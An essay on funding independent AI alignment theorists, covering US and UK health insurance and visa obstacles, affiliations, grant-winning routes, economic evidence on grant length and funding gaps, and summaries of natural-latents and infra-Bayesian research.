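Many American employers insure their workers' families, so a theorist whose spouse has such a job may pay little for health insurance. Other theorists who have just left a job can usually stay on the old employer's plan for up to 18 months if they pay the whole premium and a 2% fee. Theorists can also buy a plan on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Insurers there must accept people who are already ill and can't charge them more for it, but in most states they can charge a 64-year-old three times as much as a 21-year-old.

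The federal government pays part of the health insurance premium for people below a certain income. From 2021 to 2025 there was no upper limit, and nobody had to spend more than 8.5% of their income on a standard "benchmark" plan. The older rule returned in 2026, and help stops at four times the federal poverty line, or $62,600 for a single person and $128,600 for a family of four. People just below the limit pay 9.96% of their income for that plan.

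The table compares the two sets of rules. The premiums are based on an assumed cost of $8,000 a year for a 40-year-old's benchmark plan, as in the earlier example of a $105,000 stipend, and are adjusted for other ages using the standard federal age factors. The government subtracts half of a self-employed person's Social Security and Medicare contributions when it counts income, so the $105,000 stipend counts as about $97,600.

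| Theorist | Income counted | Full premium | Cost under the 2025 rules | Cost under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, aged 40 | $97,600 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Single, aged 40 | $70,000 | $8,000 | $5,950 | $8,000 |
| Single, aged 60 | $70,000 | $17,000 | $5,950 | $17,000 |
| Couple aged 40 with two young children | $97,600 | $25,600 | $6,200 | $9,700 |

A healthy single theorist on a six-figure stipend lost nothing in 2026, because the premium was already below 8.5% of income. The change affects people on smaller stipends, and older people most. The 60-year-old in the table now spends almost a quarter of the counted income on insurance. This is a problem for anyone recruiting experienced scientists to independent work, and a fund that bases stipends on what applicants could earn elsewhere may overlook it.

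The income limit is also a problem for people whose grants arrive irregularly. Suppose a single 40-year-old theorist expects a counted income of $60,000. They pay $5,976 for the plan and the government pays the other $2,024. If a funder then adds $5,000 in December, the year's income passes the limit and the theorist has to repay the whole $2,024 with their tax return, which takes two fifths of the extra grant before income tax. A theorist who knows this could ask the funder to pay in January instead.

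A theorist in the UK keeps the same health cover when a grant ends, because the National Health Service treats residents whether or not they have a job. Migrants on work visas pay a surcharge, which the government set in 2024 at £1,035 a year for an adult (about $1,380) and £776 for a child. This is far less than an American premium, but they must pay it in advance for the whole length of the visa. A couple with two children applying for three years would pay £10,866 before the theorist received any of the stipend.

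### Working in the United States

A theorist can work on a grant from home in any country where they already have the right to work, as long as the funder can send money there. Immigration rules matter to theorists who already live abroad as students or employees, and to those who want to be near colleagues in Berkeley or London. Indian theorists can face both payment and immigration problems, because grants are hard to send to India and the visa that Indian professionals most often use to work in the United States requires an employer.

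American immigration law counts self-employment as employment. *Using Existing Immigration Categories Creatively to Support Immigrant Entrepreneurs*, a guide from the law firm Miller Mayer, gives the example of a foreign student who ran his own used-car dealership. In 1978 the Board of Immigration Appeals held that this was employment, so he needed work authorisation. A theorist living on a stipend in Berkeley without work authorisation would probably be in a similar position, though much might depend on what the funder expected in return.

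Under long-standing rules, foreign students can usually work for themselves in their field for twelve months after graduating from an American university. That is long enough for a one-year grant but not for a renewal. Science graduates can stay for two more years only if an employer hires them and signs a training plan.

The usual next step is the H-1B visa for skilled workers, which an employer applies for and which lasts three to six years. The government grants 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Applications exceed the limit, so the government holds a lottery each spring for jobs that start in October. This timing alone makes the visa nearly useless to someone on a one-year stipend. For a grant running from 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, the theorist's employer would enter the lottery in March 2027 and the theorist could start work on 1 October, two months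 before the grant ends.

The cost has also been in dispute since September 2025, when President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition. The order covered the lottery and any other new petition, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026), and few have paid the new fee. The fee doesn't apply to people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs.

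On 8 June 2026 a federal judge struck down the payment as a tax that Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling, so the government could not collect the payment anywhere in the country (Barnes & Thornburg, *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*). But a court in Washington had found the payment lawful in December 2025, and both cases went to appeal. In September the administration extended the order for another year anyway (Anderson 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*).

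The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) also proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The charge would apparently apply to petitions for foreign graduates already in the country, whom the 2025 order does not cover. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) notes that universities and nonprofit research organisations would be exempt, and that the charge would apply to petitions filed in 2027 if the department finalises it.

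For a small funder, the proposed fee would be larger than the grant. A $100,000 stipend would cost $203,265 in the first year, enough to pay two theorists who already have the right to work. A nonprofit such as Resolution could avoid the fee if the government accepted it as a research organisation, which would give foreign theorists one more reason to take a salaried job there.

Since January 2025, a theorist can in principle get an H-1B visa through a company they control, under certain conditions, according to the law firm Cyrus D. Mehta & Partners. As first proposed, the rule limited each of the first two approvals to 18 months instead of three years and required the company to pay at least the prevailing wage for the job, according to Adhikari Law's *USCIS Announces New Rule on Specialty Occupation Definition of H-1B*. The theorist would need to form a company, persuade a funder to pay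 it, win the H-1B lottery and perhaps find $103,265, for an initial 18 months of work on a problem that might take five years.

### Visas for exceptional people and visiting scholars

The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery, and the $100,000 H-1B payment doesn't apply to it, as Envoy Global's *Understanding the $100K H-1B Fee* confirms. Applicants can't petition for themselves, but a company they own can petition for them. The American Immigration Lawyers Association reported that the immigration service made this explicit in January 2025, after an order to make immigration easier for AI experts.

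Theorists can find it hard to provide the evidence the visa requires. An applicant without a major international award has to meet at least three of eight tests, which include prizes, articles in professional publications, judging other people's work and a high salary. Alignment theorists often publish on LessWrong rather than in journals, and an immigration officer may not know how to assess that work. Even a theorist whose work Habryka can easily assess may have little to show an officer who relies on citations and press cuttings. Letters from established researchers can help explain the work.

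A green card for extraordinary ability goes further, because the applicant needs neither an employer nor a job offer, but the standard is also higher. USCIS, which decides these petitions, asks in its policy manual for sustained national or international acclaim and a plan to continue the same work (USCIS, 2025). Few people on a first or second stipend could show such acclaim.

Visiting scholars often use the J-1 exchange visa. An organisation the State Department has approved must sponsor them, and they may work only within the programme it has arranged. A theorist with an outside stipend could come as a research scholar if a university agreed to host them, but could not work alone on this visa.

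### The two main British routes

Britain offers independent theorists one good option, the Global Talent visa, which lets its holder work for an employer, for themselves or not at all, and switch between these without asking permission. Applicants don't need a sponsor, but they do need either a prize on the government's list or an endorsement as a leader or likely leader in their field. Several bodies, including the Royal Society, give these endorsements. A scientist with a senior university post or a recognised fellowship can get one fairly easily. Others must persuade reviewers with references and past work, much as they would a small funder, though the reviewers will probably know less about alignment.

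The Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from an employer that the government has licensed to sponsor migrants. The holder must do that job for at least a minimum salary, so a stipend doesn't qualify. The Alignment Project required lead researchers to have an employment contract, which was an obstacle for independents but would have suited a foreign theorist whose host university held a licence.

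| Route | Who must apply or endorse | Can the holder live on a stipend? | Main obstacle for a theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US H-1B | An employer | Only through a company they own | Lottery, October start, possible fee above $100,000 |
| US J-1 | An approved exchange sponsor | Only within the sponsor's programme | Finding a host |
| US O-1 | An employer, an agent or the theorist's own company | Yes, through the petitioner | Proving extraordinary ability |
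| US green card for extraordinary ability | The theorist | Yes | Proving sustained acclaim |
| UK Skilled Worker | A licensed employer | No | Needs a job |
| UK Global Talent | An endorsing body, or a listed prize | Yes | Winning the endorsement |

The visa routes that allow independent work are for people who have already succeeded. Newcomers, for whom a short grant is supposed to be a cheap trial, have to find an employer or stay in their home country.

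### What an affiliation provides

An independent researcher can join a virtual research institute, a charity that gives scholars an institutional affiliation but no campus or salary. The best known was the Ronin Institute, which opened in New Jersey in 2012 and dissolved in September 2024.

Some of its former members set up a charity in California in April 2025, the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0). For $100 a year, its fellows get an affiliation to put on papers, an email address, a directory listing, a vote in its elections and an online community. Applicants need the equivalent of a year at university and must attend an event first, and a decision takes about 60 days. The institute has no paid administrative staff. It doesn't currently administer grants or act as a fiscal sponsor, and it can't provide access to paid journals.

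RIIS 2.0 can therefore give a theorist an affiliation to list on papers, and perhaps some company. It can't accept grants that funders will pay only to a charity. Accepting them was the old institute's most valuable service to people living on grants. Membership doesn't make anyone an employee, so it doesn't come with a work visa or insurance.

The position of the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education (IGDORE), which describes itself as independent, is less clear. RIIS 2.0 still lists it as a place where RIIS fellows may hold a second affiliation. But Di Maio (2025), in *And what is happening at IGDORE?*, told a mailing list of former Ronin scholars that the founder had stepped down from the board and that an acting director had also left. Di Maio asked for an explanation and suspected outside pressure, but gave no evidence of it. A theorist should ask IGDORE whether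 it can still receive European grants before naming it in a budget.

Participants in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session also mentioned Theiss, another American institute, which at the time found its members by word of mouth. These institutes are now less important for theorists who only need a charity to receive money on their behalf, because Lightcone Commons provides fiscal sponsorship.

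An affiliation also doesn't provide many small things that employees take for granted. One former independent researcher regretted saving money by using an old laptop that sometimes broke and poor equipment for video calls. Another missed having an institution to promote the work and help with proofreading and graphics. A grant can pay for all of this, but newcomers who are afraid of asking for too much often don't request it.

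### Three ways to win a grant

Theorists who get past these obstacles still have to convince a funder. By Habryka's rule of thumb, they need a clear application, a trusted reference or visible writing. None of these requires a degree. Wentworth never went to graduate school, and he knew of at least a few people who thought that less than a full undergraduate education could be enough. However, a participant in the Long-Term Future Fund's session warned that academic grants may be hard to get without a doctorate or publications, even through a virtual institute.

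The clear application, which sounds like the most open of the three, favours people who already know how alignment researchers talk. Many applicants wrote as if to a research council, when Habryka would have preferred an email explaining what they planned to do. That habit puts academics at a disadvantage at first, which is unusual in research funding. Wentworth stopped short of calling "The Sequences", a very long series of essays by Yudkowsky, required reading, but he recommended them and thought that people who hadn't read them risked mistakes that would be obvious to those who had. An able mathematician in Seoul or São Paulo who has never heard of LessWrong therefore begins with months of unpaid reading in English.

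Relying on references favours applicants who live near the funders' friends. Wentworth noted that writing posts and comments eventually creates connections, but that this takes quite a while, especially outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Immigration rules also keep some foreigners from working in Berkeley, and so from meeting people who could vouch for them. The effect may be strongest for theorists, because fund managers depend most on references when judging theoretical work.

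Visible writing is the fairest route, because anyone can publish on LessWrong for free and under any name, but it still takes time. Wentworth wanted newcomers to set out their intuitions, their reasons for choosing a problem, possible tests of the theory and what success would look like. He also warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, and advised people to message these researchers and ask for comments. Someone who is too shy to do this, or doesn't know it is normal, may conclude from the silence that their work is bad.

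The three routes can partly replace one another. An applicant without connections who has six free months can write, and a busy applicant with good connections can ask for a reference. An applicant with neither connections nor much free time has only the application form.

In 2020 Gleave considered helping grantees find their next funder through something like the "demo days" where start-ups pitch to investors. He doubted that there were enough potential funders to make this worthwhile. Lightcone Commons now partly fills this role by showing each application to many donors.

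### Does the filter select for initiative?

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that these obstacles help funders identify suitable people. Independent theorists have to choose their own problems, manage their own time and keep going without praise. Someone who has saved for a year, published good posts and found a way round the visa rules has shown those qualities. A funder that removed every obstacle would need another way to recognise these qualities.

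The claim that these requirements select for initiative is strongest for writing, because publishing an original argument about alignment is a small sample of the job. It is much weaker for savings, insurance and visas. Suppose 200 people could do useful theory, and 40 of them have unusual initiative. If 80% of those 40 and 20% of the other 160 publish something good, the funder sees 32 of each kind, so the writing requirement has raised the share with initiative from one in five to one in two. Now suppose that only 40% of each group can afford the unpaid months. About 13 of each kind remain. The share is still one in two, so the second filter has removed about 38 of the 64 candidates without helping the funder identify those with initiative.

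Losing those 38 may not matter to a funder with little money. If it had 20 stipends and couldn't tell the 64 apart, it would expect to support ten people with initiative in either case. The loss matters when the funder can rank the candidates, since the best 20 of 64 should be better than the best 20 of 26. It also matters when there is more money, because a funder with 60 stipends could fill them from the larger group but not from the smaller one. So the filters did less damage in 2023, when funds were turning away good applicants, than they will if AI philanthropy grows as expected.

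Initiative probably does help people save money or qualify for an O-1, so the two filters are not fully independent. But studies of other workers suggest that the practical barriers matter a good deal by themselves. Roach and Skrentny (2019) found that foreign science and engineering PhDs from American universities applied to start-ups and received offers from them as often as Americans did, but were only about half as likely to work for one. Since these graduates had the initiative to apply and the start-ups wanted them, the likeliest explanation for the difference is visas, which a large company can sponsor far more easily than a small one. A stipend comes with no sponsorship at all, so the effect on independent research could be larger.

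To test whether health insurance keeps people in their jobs, the economists Fairlie, Kapur and Gates compared Americans just under 65 with those just over it. At 65, Americans qualify for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and no longer need an employer's plan. The researchers found that business ownership rose at that age, with no similar jump at neighbouring ages. People don't suddenly become more enterprising at 65, so some of those who had stayed in their jobs must have been capable of working for themselves earlier. The effect may be smaller for theorists, who are mostly much younger and often healthy, but it should be larger for anyone with a chronic illness or a sick child.

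Both studies concern other workers, and neither measured the quality of their work. Still, they give good reason to doubt that everyone who stays out of independent research lacks drive. Möhn found that drive doesn't guarantee a place, either.

One participant in the 2020 question session said that if a career is too competitive, people start to optimise for whatever gets them hired. This participant thought it good for the field to have a minority of researchers outside universities and respected organisations, free from the pressures there. If only people with savings can afford to join that minority, it will be smaller and less varied than it could be.

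Small funders can make it easier for people without savings to enter the field, at little cost. Wentworth suggested that students apply for a grant to try an alignment project over a summer. At $5,000 a month, three months cost $15,000, so a fund could support six people for a summer for less than one $100,000 stipend. Newcomers could use the time to do the reading and write the posts that they now have to fund from savings. Foreign students in the United States would first have to check that their visas allowed them to take the money.

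## Evidence from other sciences on longer funding

Visa rules and insurance costs affect who applies for a stipend. Supporters of longer grants also claim that the same theorist would choose deeper problems with three years of funding secured instead of one. Nobody has tested this on alignment theorists. Economists have tested similar claims on professors and medical researchers, but long funding may change both how researchers behave and which researchers apply, and these effects are hard to separate.

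Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 theorists apply for one-year stipends and 30 of them would work on a risky problem. The funder switches to three-year grants, which persuades six of the other 70 to take a risk, a treatment effect of six percentage points. The longer grants also attract 50 new applicants who would not have left their jobs for a single year. If 30 of the newcomers would work on risky problems, the share of all 150 applicants who would do so is 44%. If only ten would, it is 31%. Somebody comparing applicants before and after the switch would attribute an increase of 14 points to the longer grants in the first case and less than one point in the second, although the grants persuaded the same six people in both.

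### What professors would do with a longer grant

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 of the largest American research universities. Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked, without having to apply. The grant's total, between $100,000 and $2 million, and its length, between two and ten years, were set at random. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Because the grants were assigned at random, differences in the answers come from the grants and not from who wanted them.

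The table converts the estimates into the effect of tripling a grant's length, its total, or both. A funder triples both when it replaces $100,000 for one year with $300,000 for three. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Change | Professors who chose it | Length tripled | Total tripled | Both tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 36% | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1 | +2 | +3 |
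| Move in new directions | 33% | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Improve accuracy | 17% | +2 | 0 | +2 |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Myers and Tham could be confident only that longer and larger grants make speed less of a priority, and that larger grants go into expanding existing projects. They took no position on whether slower science is better. Carey could read the lower priority on speed as room to think, while Chen, who suspected that security makes people less productive, could read it as slack.

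On average, grant length barely changed the professors' willingness to take risks. But the effect of length was about 10 percentage points greater for professors with tenure, whose jobs are permanent, for each log-point increase in length (multiplying it by about 2.72). Tripling a grant's length would therefore widen the gap between tenured and untenured professors by about 11 points.

The 10-point gap is the difference between the effects on tenured and untenured professors, not the effect on tenured professors alone. About 59% of the sample had tenure, so if the average effect is 1 point per log-point, tenured professors moved about 5 points towards risk and untenured ones about 5 points away from it. This split is rough, because Myers and Tham estimated the gap while holding other characteristics constant. They think a longer grant encourages risk-taking only in people who already have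 job security, a reputation or resources to fall back on. A longer grant doesn't change the date of an untenured professor's tenure review.

This evidence is based on what people said they would do with hypothetical funding, and only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. The respondents' stated salaries mostly matched public records, and their publications and grants resembled those of people who didn't reply. Those checks make dishonest or unrepresentative answers less likely, but people can still be wrong about what they would do.

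### What professors would give up for more time

The survey also described a grant of two to five years with a stated total, and asked each professor what total would make a grant of six to ten years equally attractive. Myers and Tham estimated that a professor with an average grant, about $782,000 over three and a half years, would give up about $57,000 of it for one more year. When they excluded the tenth of the sample most willing to make this trade, the estimate fell to about $34,000.

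In their model, a grant of A dollars over D years is worth A^0.77 × D^0.23 to a researcher. Extrapolated to the size of a stipend, the model implies that a professor with $100,000 to spend in one year would accept about $72,000 if they had three years to spend it. That trade is reasonable for professors, whose salaries average about $157,000 and mostly don't depend on grants. A theorist living on the grant would have $24,000 a year. A longer grant mainly gives professors more time to spend the same money, whereas Carey was asking for three times as much money.

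The professors who most wanted extra time were more risk-averse and tended to be younger. They also did cheaper research and found it harder to raise money elsewhere. Those last two traits fit most independent theorists, who probably value time more than the average professor does. But if theorists resemble professors in their attitudes to risk, longer grants would appeal most to the cautious ones. That would complicate the case for long grants, because the invented example with ten risk-takers among 50 newcomers would be closer to the truth than the one with 30.

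Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably matters more by affecting who pursues it than by changing what recipients do. They expected that changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, the range funders usually consider, would shift a professor's chance of choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They inferred the effect on who pursues a grant from differences in professors' preferences, and did not observe anyone choosing between real grants.

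### Long appointments in medical research

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his funding would end if he had nothing to show in time. He needed four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed. A funder that renewed his grant every year would have asked three times for results he didn't have. We rarely hear from scientists whose similarly risky projects failed, so his case doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

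Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked at what happens to whole groups. They followed 73 life scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy private foundation, between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mainly on the NIH. The two funders' terms differ in much more than length, and both differ from an alignment stipend:

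| | NIH project grant | Howard Hughes appointment | Alignment stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years | Six months to a year |
| First renewal | As strict as later ones | Lenient | At the LTFF, stricter than the first grant |
| After a refusal | Money stops | Two more years of support | Money stops |
| What the funder backs | A defined project | A person | Either |
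| Feedback | Varies widely in quality | Detailed, from leading scientists | Usually little |

Howard Hughes picks scientists who are already stars, so a plain comparison would mostly reflect whom it chose. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability p of appointment from their earlier record, mainly the number of highly cited papers they had published as head of their own laboratory. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group and weighted each remaining prize winner by p/(1 − p), so that one with an even chance of appointment counts as one person and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. The weighted prize winners resemble the Howard Hughes group as it was before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues then compared how much each group's output changed afterwards, which also removes any fixed difference in talent.

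By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers in the top 5% for citations by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. The unadjusted gap in the top 1% was 162%, so a good part of the apparent advantage came from selection. Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier paper after allowing for the year of publication. Better scientists would normally have more hits and fewer flops, so a rise in both suggests that the Howard Hughes scientists were taking bigger risks. The evidence on flops is weaker than the evidence on hits, because on another measure, papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field, the increase could easily have been chance.

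For about three years after appointment, the two groups' output was much the same. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder judging them by citations after one year would have seen no benefit, and a three-year grant would have ended before one appeared. The institute avoided this problem by making its first review lenient. About 85% of the scientists passed it, and how much they had published made no detectable difference. At the second review 72% passed, and each additional paper since the first review raised the chance of passing by about 2.4 percentage points.

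A funder can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from longer funding, because Howard Hughes also gave more money, more freedom and better criticism. Its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues thought the prestige of the appointment explained little, but they couldn't rule out that the institute's judges recognised people who were about to branch out anyway. They also doubted that the model would scale easily, partly because the detailed reviews take up so much of leading scientists' time. The blog Nintil called the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubted that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

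### What happens when the money lapses

Funding security also matters to people who don't choose research problems. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the staff of laboratories whose main NIH grant had come up for renewal. They included only successful renewals, so every interruption was a delay, not a rejection. About a fifth of these grants had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and the median gap among those was 88 days.

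The economists linked university payrolls to American tax records and compared people in laboratories whose funding was interrupted with people in similar laboratories whose funding arrived on time. Their main group was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had a single large NIH grant. After an interruption, these people were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of the additional people without American jobs seem to have left the country. Those affected who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than peers whose funding was not interrupted.

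The professors who ran the laboratories were not affected in this way, since their universities kept employing them. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, with a rise of 6.1 points. Staff in laboratories with more than one large grant were unaffected, because their laboratories had other money to pay them. Gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so much of the damage probably comes early, when people start looking for other work. One laboratory head told the economists about a technician who had moved to a new job by the time the money came.

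An earlier paper by Tham found that interrupted laboratories halved their spending over fifteen months around the delay, according to *Science, interrupted* (2023), a summary by IRIS, the research institute that supplied the payroll data. In the worst month, they cut spending by more than 90%, mostly by paying people less.

These studies show that a short delay can end a research career even after the funder has decided that the work deserves more money, though they can't show what the lost staff would have discovered. A theorist with living costs of $5,000 a month would need about $14,500 to cover an 88-day gap.

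### Security at different stages of a career

Rime wanted to give researchers a basic income so that they wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Japanese universities used to do something similar on a small scale, giving each professor's research group an automatic allowance of very roughly $25,000 a year. Professors could also compete for grants. For *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), Wang, Lee and Walsh asked Japanese professors how they had paid for particular projects, and analysed 1,334 of the resulting papers, published between 2001 and 2006. They scored a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers seldom cite together.

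On average, papers from projects with competitive money scored 0.35 higher for novelty than papers that relied on the automatic allowance, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Senior professors accounted for this advantage. Among assistant professors, papers with competitive money scored 0.34 lower. Papers led by women also scored lower with competitive money, by about 0.55, but women led only about 70 of the papers.

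Wang and colleagues also tried to separate selection from treatment by asking whether each project had gone as planned. If it had, the grant probably hadn't changed its course, so any difference in novelty would come from which projects the reviewers chose. Among assistant professors, competitively funded papers scored about 0.2 lower on novelty than the others when the project had gone as planned and about 1.3 lower when it had not. This suggests that reviewers passed over unusual ideas from junior researchers and that the grant then made those researchers more conventional. Wang and colleagues call the test's assumptions "perhaps heroic", and they had no data on rejected proposals. The pattern still fits rime's p² argument, though the need to persuade a funder seems to harm well-known researchers much less.

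European evidence conflicts with Myers and Tham's findings on who responds to a long grant. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises a 2022 study by Veugelers and colleagues of the European Research Council, whose grants last up to five years. Early-career winners became more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but advanced researchers did not. Myers and Tham randomly assigned hypothetical grants, whereas Veugelers and colleagues compared actual winners and losers, who may have differed in ways the council's reviewers could see. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that five years of generous funding gives a junior scientist something close to tenure, while an extra year or two on an ordinary American grant does not.

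Tenure is the longest form of funding. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), a study of American academics, found that they moved towards more novel topics after getting tenure, and that a smaller share of their papers became hits. Outside the laboratory sciences, they also tended to publish less. Alignment theory is closer to mathematics or economics than to laboratory work, so this drop in output gives some support to Chen's suspicion about secure jobs. But researchers who took on harder problems would also publish less. The study didn't follow people who failed to get tenure, so it can't show how much of the change came from security and how much from age.

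The newest work, *Science Utopia?* (2026), is a simulation in which language-model agents played the researchers. Communities full of bold explorers lost more of their members over time, but this is at most a hint about how people behave.

### What carries over to a theorist working alone

The finding about funding gaps transfers best to independent theorists, because they choose problems as freely as professors but have no more job security than laboratory technicians. Theorists on stipends have no university to keep paying them, and most have no second grant, so they are in the position of the staff who left rather than the professors who stayed. Their gaps may do more harm than those in the NIH data, because a laboratory can sometimes find a little money elsewhere. But a theorist who goes back to industry for three months can keep working on the problem in the evenings, which a biologist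 without a laboratory can't do.

It is less clear whether a longer grant would make a theorist take more risks. Theorists lack tenure, and in the American survey only tenured professors became more willing to take risks. But an untenured professor must satisfy a tenure committee however long the grant lasts, while a theorist may have no deadline except the renewal. Extending a grant from one year to three would therefore change a theorist's situation more than a professor's, and the European result suggests that people early in their careers can respond to enough security. The effect on haste should carry over to theorists more easily, because it appeared among professors generally.

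The Howard Hughes effect would almost certainly not be the same size for independent alignment theorists. The Howard Hughes scientists were already among the best in their fields and ran groups of 10 to 25 people. Citation counts would also be a poor measure for theorists who publish mainly on forums. Theorists may see benefits sooner, since they have no equipment to replace or staff to retrain when they change direction. But some of the delay came from the scientists' caution. When Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay, some said they had waited for their first renewal before branching out. A theorist who has watched a fund close might also wait, whatever the terms of the grant.

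None of these studies compares one-year funding with three-year funding. The short grants in the Howard Hughes comparison, from the NIH, are as long as the grants Carey wanted for theorists, and the shortest grant in the American survey lasted two years. If the benefit of each additional year shrinks as grants get longer, going from one year to three could matter more than any difference these economists measured.

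A funder could measure the effect of longer grants by choosing its grantees first and then randomly assigning them one or three years of funding, but there are too few theorists to detect a modest effect. Suppose 30% of those on one-year grants choose risky problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, the funder would need about 350 people in each group. With 20 in each, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 70%.

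## What alignment theory on short grants has produced

There may be too few alignment theorists to run an experiment, but some have worked on one problem for years. The funds' reports give the size and date of many of their grants, and theorists tend to publish on forums as they go, so a reader can compare what a line of work had produced after a year with what it eventually produced.

### From natural abstractions to natural latents

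In early 2021 Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis was a broad conjecture about minds. If it is true, a system trained only to predict the world will learn something close to the human idea of a tree or a person, and its makers will have less to teach it. In April 2021 Wentworth received a $35,000 grant for tools to test the hypothesis.

Hubinger evaluated Wentworth's application, and the Long-Term Future Fund published his reasons for supporting it. Hubinger found the project very exciting, but would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had already done good work deserved "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to follow ideas that other people found unpromising. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two theorists with ties to MIRI, also wanted the work to continue.

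By the end of August, five months into the grant, Wentworth had a theorem he called the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. The only information that survives a very long chain of steps is what every step preserves almost perfectly. In a box of gas, collisions soon scramble any record of where one molecule started, but they conserve energy, so distant parts of the gas can still carry information about its energy.

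More short grants followed. A private donor paid the $50,000 for six months of open-ended research, and the LTFF gave $45,000 to Wentworth's apprentice. The LTFF was paying Wentworth again in mid-2023. In December 2023, 32 months after the original grant, he and his collaborator David Lorell posted the first full mathematical treatment of "natural latents". The polished version, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), acknowledges funding from the LTFF and the SFF.

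The paper concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that connects the observations, so that someone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one observation by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. They add a stricter condition, redundancy, under which the variable can be worked out from either observation alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in either part gives the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one part by looking at those in the other.

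Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure of computing her variable from Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If each observation alone reveals her variable, both observations contain that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything the observations have in common, so it must contain hers. Conversely, Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his hidden variable. Alice can compute her variable in both cases only if each observation alone reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

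The theorem still holds when the conditions are only roughly true. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, the same side comes up more often in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority Carol noted.

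Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular AI system uses them. It also assumes that both agents make the same predictions and can agree on how to divide the world into observations. Wentworth and Lorell argue that efficient systems will often converge on natural latents where they exist, but they offer this as a reasonable expectation, not a theorem. The 2021 grant was for testing whether minds share concepts. Four years later, the main product was a precise account of when shared concepts are guaranteed, which such a test arguably needs first.

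The large grants came more than a year after the main theorems were public. The two public grants to Wentworth in 2021 total $85,000, while the SFF's 2025 recommendations for him and Lorell total $488,000.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme

Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in July 2018. Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, which is how much worse it does than an agent that knew its environment from the start. Regret is hard to limit when the environment contains traps, which are irreversible mistakes. In a 2019 paper that built on her earlier posts, Kosoy showed that an agent can keep its regret low despite traps if it can hand risky decisions to a trusted adviser.

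Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, addresses another problem. A standard Bayesian agent assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the world completely. No real agent can hold such a hypothesis, because the agent is only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then picks the action with the best guaranteed result.

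Suppose an agent knows only that between 40% and 70% of the balls in an urn are red, and it can choose between a certain $45 and a bet that pays $100 on red. A Bayesian who considers every share in that range equally likely values the bet at $55 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at its lowest expected payoff, $40, and takes the $45. The aim of infra-Bayesianism is to prove that agents that reason this way can learn well in worlds too complicated for them to model.

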